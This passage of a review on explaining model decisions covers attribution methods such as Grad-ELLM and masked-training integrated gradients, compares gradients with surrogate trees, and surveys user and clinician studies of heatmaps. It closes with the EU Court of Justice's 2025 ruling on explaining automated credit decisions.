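Here m is the number of tokens. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 average 0.5, and their squares, 0.81, 0.16 and 0.04, average 0.34. Squaring keeps the scores in the same order, but the test now keeps about a third of the tokens instead of half. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and combine the results into one number.

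They also propose an attribution method, Grad-ELLM, which combines attention with gradients. In each layer, the score of token i is:

H_i = ReLU(Σ_c w_c·λ_i·v_ic)

The gradient w_c is the slope of the next token's logit with respect to entry c of the attention output. v_ic is entry c of token i's value vector, and λ_i is a rescaled match between query and key that replaces the softmax weight. In the three-word model, only word 2 gets a score above zero. Word 1 has a value of zero, so its score leaves out its effect on the other attention weights, and ReLU removes word 3's negative contribution.

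Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models that Huang and Chan tested. On one, it scored 0.919, ahead of DeepLIFT at 0.887, but most of that lead came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. On the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM came fourth out of nine, averaging 0.55 against 0.57 for attention. On the second model, it led DeepLIFT by only 0.003.

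No method was clearly best on sufficiency. The best average was 0.505 on one model and 0.467 on the other, and raw attention from the last layer was within 0.012 of the best on both. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the text. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context or the methods rank the wrong tokens highest. Either way, the result only weakly supports heat maps that highlight just a few words.

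### Training a model on missing words

Tests that zero out or delete tokens give the model unfamiliar inputs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, change the model's training instead. Their model, Steerling-8B, learns by predicting tokens that a special mask token has replaced. The proportion of masked tokens varies from none to all, so the model trains on texts with many different parts missing.

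They require a faithful attribution to meet two conditions. The first, validity, is that training must have included the kind of altered input that the test uses. The second, agreement, is that the attribution must predict the effect of the alteration:

|actual change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

Here ξ is the largest error the user will accept. Masked training helps with validity but doesn't guarantee agreement. All eight inputs are valid in the three-word model, yet the gradient greatly overestimates the effect of removing word 2.

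Steerling-8B's attributions come from integrated gradients, with the mask token as the baseline. Madsen and colleagues say the path from the mask to the real token runs through states the model was trained on. That seems right only for the two ends, because training either masks a token completely or leaves it alone. The points in between are mixtures of the mask and token vectors. Replacing one token at a time with the mask would avoid these mixtures, but it requires a separate run for each token.

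This approach doesn't help with a model already trained without masks. Fine-tuning it on masked text would make the tests more valid, but it would also change the model. Basu and Chakraborty raise this objection to an earlier fine-tuning method because they want to know whether an explanation is faithful to the model people actually use.

### Comparisons that include trees

Few direct comparisons include surrogate trees. *XALIGN* (2026) notes that well-known tools for exploring models don't let users analyse rules and attributions from the same model together. The surrogates in the comparisons above, such as LIME, are linear. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that averaged attention did nearly as well as their linear surrogates for some language models but not others.

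A deletion test is hard to apply to a tree because a tree returns a path of questions instead of a score for each word. The test could treat the words on the path as the selected words, but this would discard much of the tree's content. For 111, the one-question tree and the gradient would both select word 2 and get identical scores.

The agreement condition suggests a fairer comparison, because gradients and trees can both predict what happens when the input changes. The table uses the numerical tree with two questions, one about word 2 and one about word 1.

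| Change to 111 | Actual change in output | Predicted by gradient | Predicted by tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove word 1 | +0.50 | +0.54 | +0.55 |
| Remove word 2 | −0.625 | −1.09 | −0.66 |
| Remove word 3 | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0 |

The tree is much more accurate for word 2, while the gradient is better for word 3, which the tree leaves out. The tree has an advantage because it was fitted to all eight outputs, including the three it has to predict, whereas the gradient uses only the model's behaviour very close to 111. Attention weights can't be compared this way without a rule for turning them into predicted changes, such as multiplying each weight by the word's value.

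## What people do with extracted evidence

People who see an explanation may like it, use it to predict what the model will do, or make better decisions because of it. Researchers often measure one of these outcomes and draw conclusions about another, but the three can differ widely even when the same people look at the same heatmaps.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports tests with 950 online participants. In one test, 50 people saw photographs of birds, each with four Grad-CAM heatmaps explaining four possible species, whose names were hidden. When the model had misidentified the bird, the heatmaps helped participants identify the model's answer but not the correct species. They picked the model's answer 53.6% of the time and the correct species 26.4% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

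Participants in these tests still valued explanations. They would switch to a model without explanations only if it was more accurate, on average by 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones.

### Predicting a model from a heatmap

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested how accurate a heatmap must be before people can use it to predict a model's answers. They simulated an AI that sorted wavy lines into two classes, depending on whether one short stretch contained a peak or a dip. Each line had other peaks and dips of similar size, so people needed the heatmap to find the stretch that determined the class. The 200 participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more. Each participant saw heatmaps at one of four accuracy levels.

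| Overlap between heatmap and true region | Predictions that were correct | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Even with perfect heatmaps, only 23 of 51 people got at least 80% of their predictions right (guessing would score 50%), and 11 of those 23 couldn't name the rule. With heatmaps at 55% overlap, people did little better than guessing, yet 37% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with perfect heatmaps.

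A better faithfulness score may therefore make no difference to users. Baer and colleagues could rule out a difference of 10 points or more between 55% and 70% overlap, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Their heatmaps were also artificial and had only one kind of error, a sideways shift, while real attributions can go wrong in other ways.

### Spotting a model's mistakes

People often have to decide whether to accept a prediction. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, gave this task to 320 people. Everyone saw a photograph, the model's label and its confidence. Some also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, others a heatmap from a program that finds the most prominent object in a picture without using the classifier, and others three similar training images with the same label. Two-thirds of the labels were wrong, half of those because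 the researchers had altered the image to fool the model. The table shows how often people were right to accept or reject the label.

| Extra information | General photographs | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heatmap unrelated to the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Grad-CAM heatmaps made almost no difference, and the unrelated heatmap did about as well. One reason is that heatmaps often highlight the main object whether or not the label is right. Showing people similar images helped with general photographs, where they could see that a bird didn't match its supposed species, but made them do worse on dog breeds that most people can't tell apart.

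Heatmaps appeared more useful when Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how often easy and hard cases occur. On general photographs, people with heatmaps did up to 4 points better than people with confidence scores alone. But people shown the unrelated heatmap also did better than the model alone, so some of this gain may come from heatmaps drawing attention to the object.

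Heatmaps that covered the labelled object more closely didn't reliably help people. The correlation between coverage and people's accuracy ranged from −0.12 to 0.22. This weakens the case for judging attributions by how well boxes derived from them fit the objects, as the early papers on saliency maps and Grad-CAM did.

Saporta and colleagues made a similar comparison for chest X-rays in 2022, using areas that radiologists had outlined. Grad-CAM generally came closest of the seven methods they tested, but all seven matched the outlines significantly worse than other radiologists did. The gap was widest for small or irregularly shaped abnormalities. As with boxes around objects, a poor match isn't necessarily a fault in the heatmap, because the model may rely on something a radiologist would ignore.

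#### Finding a planted signal

Finding a fault in a whole model is harder than rejecting one wrong label. In a 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some of the classifiers relied on a planted signal, and the researchers warned only half of the participants that this might happen.

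The faulty classifiers got a median rating of 4 without explanations and a neutral 3 with SmoothGrad, with or without the warning. SmoothGrad may have made people more cautious, but they didn't reject the classifiers. The only group to reject them, with a median of 2, had received the warning and used a method that tests for concepts named in advance.

### Clinicians and biased models

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues that tested whether professionals notice when a heatmap highlights the wrong part of an image. The study, published in 2023, involved 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused each patient's breathing failure. Half saw only an AI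 model's predictions, and the other half also saw heatmaps on the chest X-rays. Some of the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased.

Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed.

| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

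With the biased models, heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the lost accuracy. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the true effect could be a modest benefit or a small harm. The heatmaps clearly marked irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but the clinicians still followed the biased predictions too often.

Rizzo et al. argue that black-box models shouldn't be used without a way to explain them, because otherwise we can't be certain that they have learned the right features. The clinician study is consistent with this, but it suggests that someone should check those features before a hospital uses the model, because a busy clinician looking at one patient is poorly placed to do so.

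#### Results across clinical studies

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Explanations improved understanding in 25 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, trust in 24 of 33, and diagnostic decisions in 23 of 34. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong predictions. Two found that they do, and two found that they make matters worse. Most of the 51 studies were small, with a median of 10 clinicians.

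The 23 positive results for decisions also need careful interpretation, because comparing explained AI with no AI doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. In 2024, Jin and colleagues measured the two effects separately in a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% with SmoothGrad maps added. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes that the maps prompted were mistakes.

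More recent results are mixed. In 2025, Rezaeian and colleagues found that adding detail to the explanations lowered the diagnostic accuracy of 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer. That year, Liu, Zhou and colleagues reported that a system with Grad-CAM improved the grading of narrowed neck arteries at three medical centres. As with the neurosurgeons, most of that improvement could have come from the predictions. In 2020, Carlile and colleagues gave 45 emergency physicians predictions with Grad-CAM during routine work, and the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

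### Trees and highlighted text

Far fewer user studies cover attention weights and surrogate trees than gradients. Of the 101 uses of explanation methods in the 51 clinical studies, 45 involved gradient-based methods, two involved attention maps and one involved decision trees. In the tree study, by Bergomi and colleagues (2025), ten clinicians compared several explanation formats and preferred SHAP in 58% of cases. They accepted the model's predictions 86% of the time, although the researchers had deliberately included cases that the model got wrong.

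A tree's size affects whether people can use it. Kim and colleagues tested ProtoTree, an image classifier that is itself a tree, so the path an image takes through it is the model's real computation. Each branch checks whether part of the image resembles a stored example. The full tree has 511 of these checks, which overwhelmed people in a pilot study, so the main study asked participants to make only the last two decisions.

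Even then, they reached the correct species just 33.8% of the time, against 25% for guessing. They understood how trees work, scoring 86.5% on practice questions about a simpler one. They struggled because their judgements of whether two image parts looked alike had almost no correlation (0.06) with the model's. A short path is of little use if people's answers at each step differ from the model's. This is a serious problem for soft trees that use image filters, but less so for surrogate trees that split on quantities such as income.

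Nguyen and colleagues cite experiments in which highlighted text improved people's accuracy in answering questions and detecting fake reviews. But they also cite Bansal and colleagues, who traced such gains to people accepting the model's answers more often, whether right or wrong. If a model is right 85% of the time and a person working alone is right 75% of the time, anything that persuades the person to accept every answer from the model will raise their accuracy by 10 percentage points, even if it contains no information about the model.

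These experiments are also weak evidence about attention in particular. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes how the scores behind highlighted words can come from attention weights, gradients, Shapley values or deletion tests. A reader who sees only the colours can't tell which extractor produced them.

### What a display suggests

A display can encourage an interpretation the extracted evidence doesn't support. If we coloured the words of input 111 in the three-word model by attention weight, word 1 would be the brightest. Shown next to the label "favourable", word 1 would look like the main reason for that label, even though it lowers the output.

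Colour also shows location better than meaning. Baer and colleagues' perfect heatmaps marked the right stretch of each line, but people still had to work out whether a peak or a dip mattered there. In 23 cases, people described the AI's rule by the highlighted areas without mentioning the line underneath. Highlighted words have a similar limit. In Sun's example of checking a claim about someone called Rodney against a source text, highlighting the name doesn't show whether the model connected the Rodney in the claim with the Rodney in the source.

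Changing what people are shown can improve their decisions. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues asked people to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw a model's prediction and how strongly features such as the house's age supported it. A second group saw the evidence for and against all three price ranges, but not the prediction. The second group made better decisions and repeated fewer of the model's mistakes, but also missed slightly more of its correct answers. A third group, which saw only the evidence for the hidden prediction, did worse than the second, so hiding the prediction does not by itself explain the improvement.

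This approach seems to depend on people being able to judge the evidence themselves. Most people have some idea of how age affects a house's price. In the bird test, however, people saw heatmaps for four species side by side and couldn't find the right species when the model was wrong.

### What the law asks for

European Union law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are made without human involvement and have legal or similarly significant effects. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained what this right means in Case C-203/22. The case arose after a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

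The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step qualifies. A printout of a model's attention weights would presumably fail for the same reason, even though every number would be correct. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

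A surrogate tree's rules are short and easy to understand, but they describe the procedure of a second model, not the one that actually made the decision. If the tree gives a different answer from the company's model for an applicant, as the one-question tree does for input 111 with the 0.55 cutoff, that person would receive reasons for a decision the company never made.

The Court also said that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A company could use a surrogate tree to find a promising change, such as a higher income, and then run the real model on the altered application. If the decision changes, the company can truthfully tell the applicant that a higher income would have led to approval. The statement is based on the real model's output, so it holds even if the tree is wrong elsewhere.
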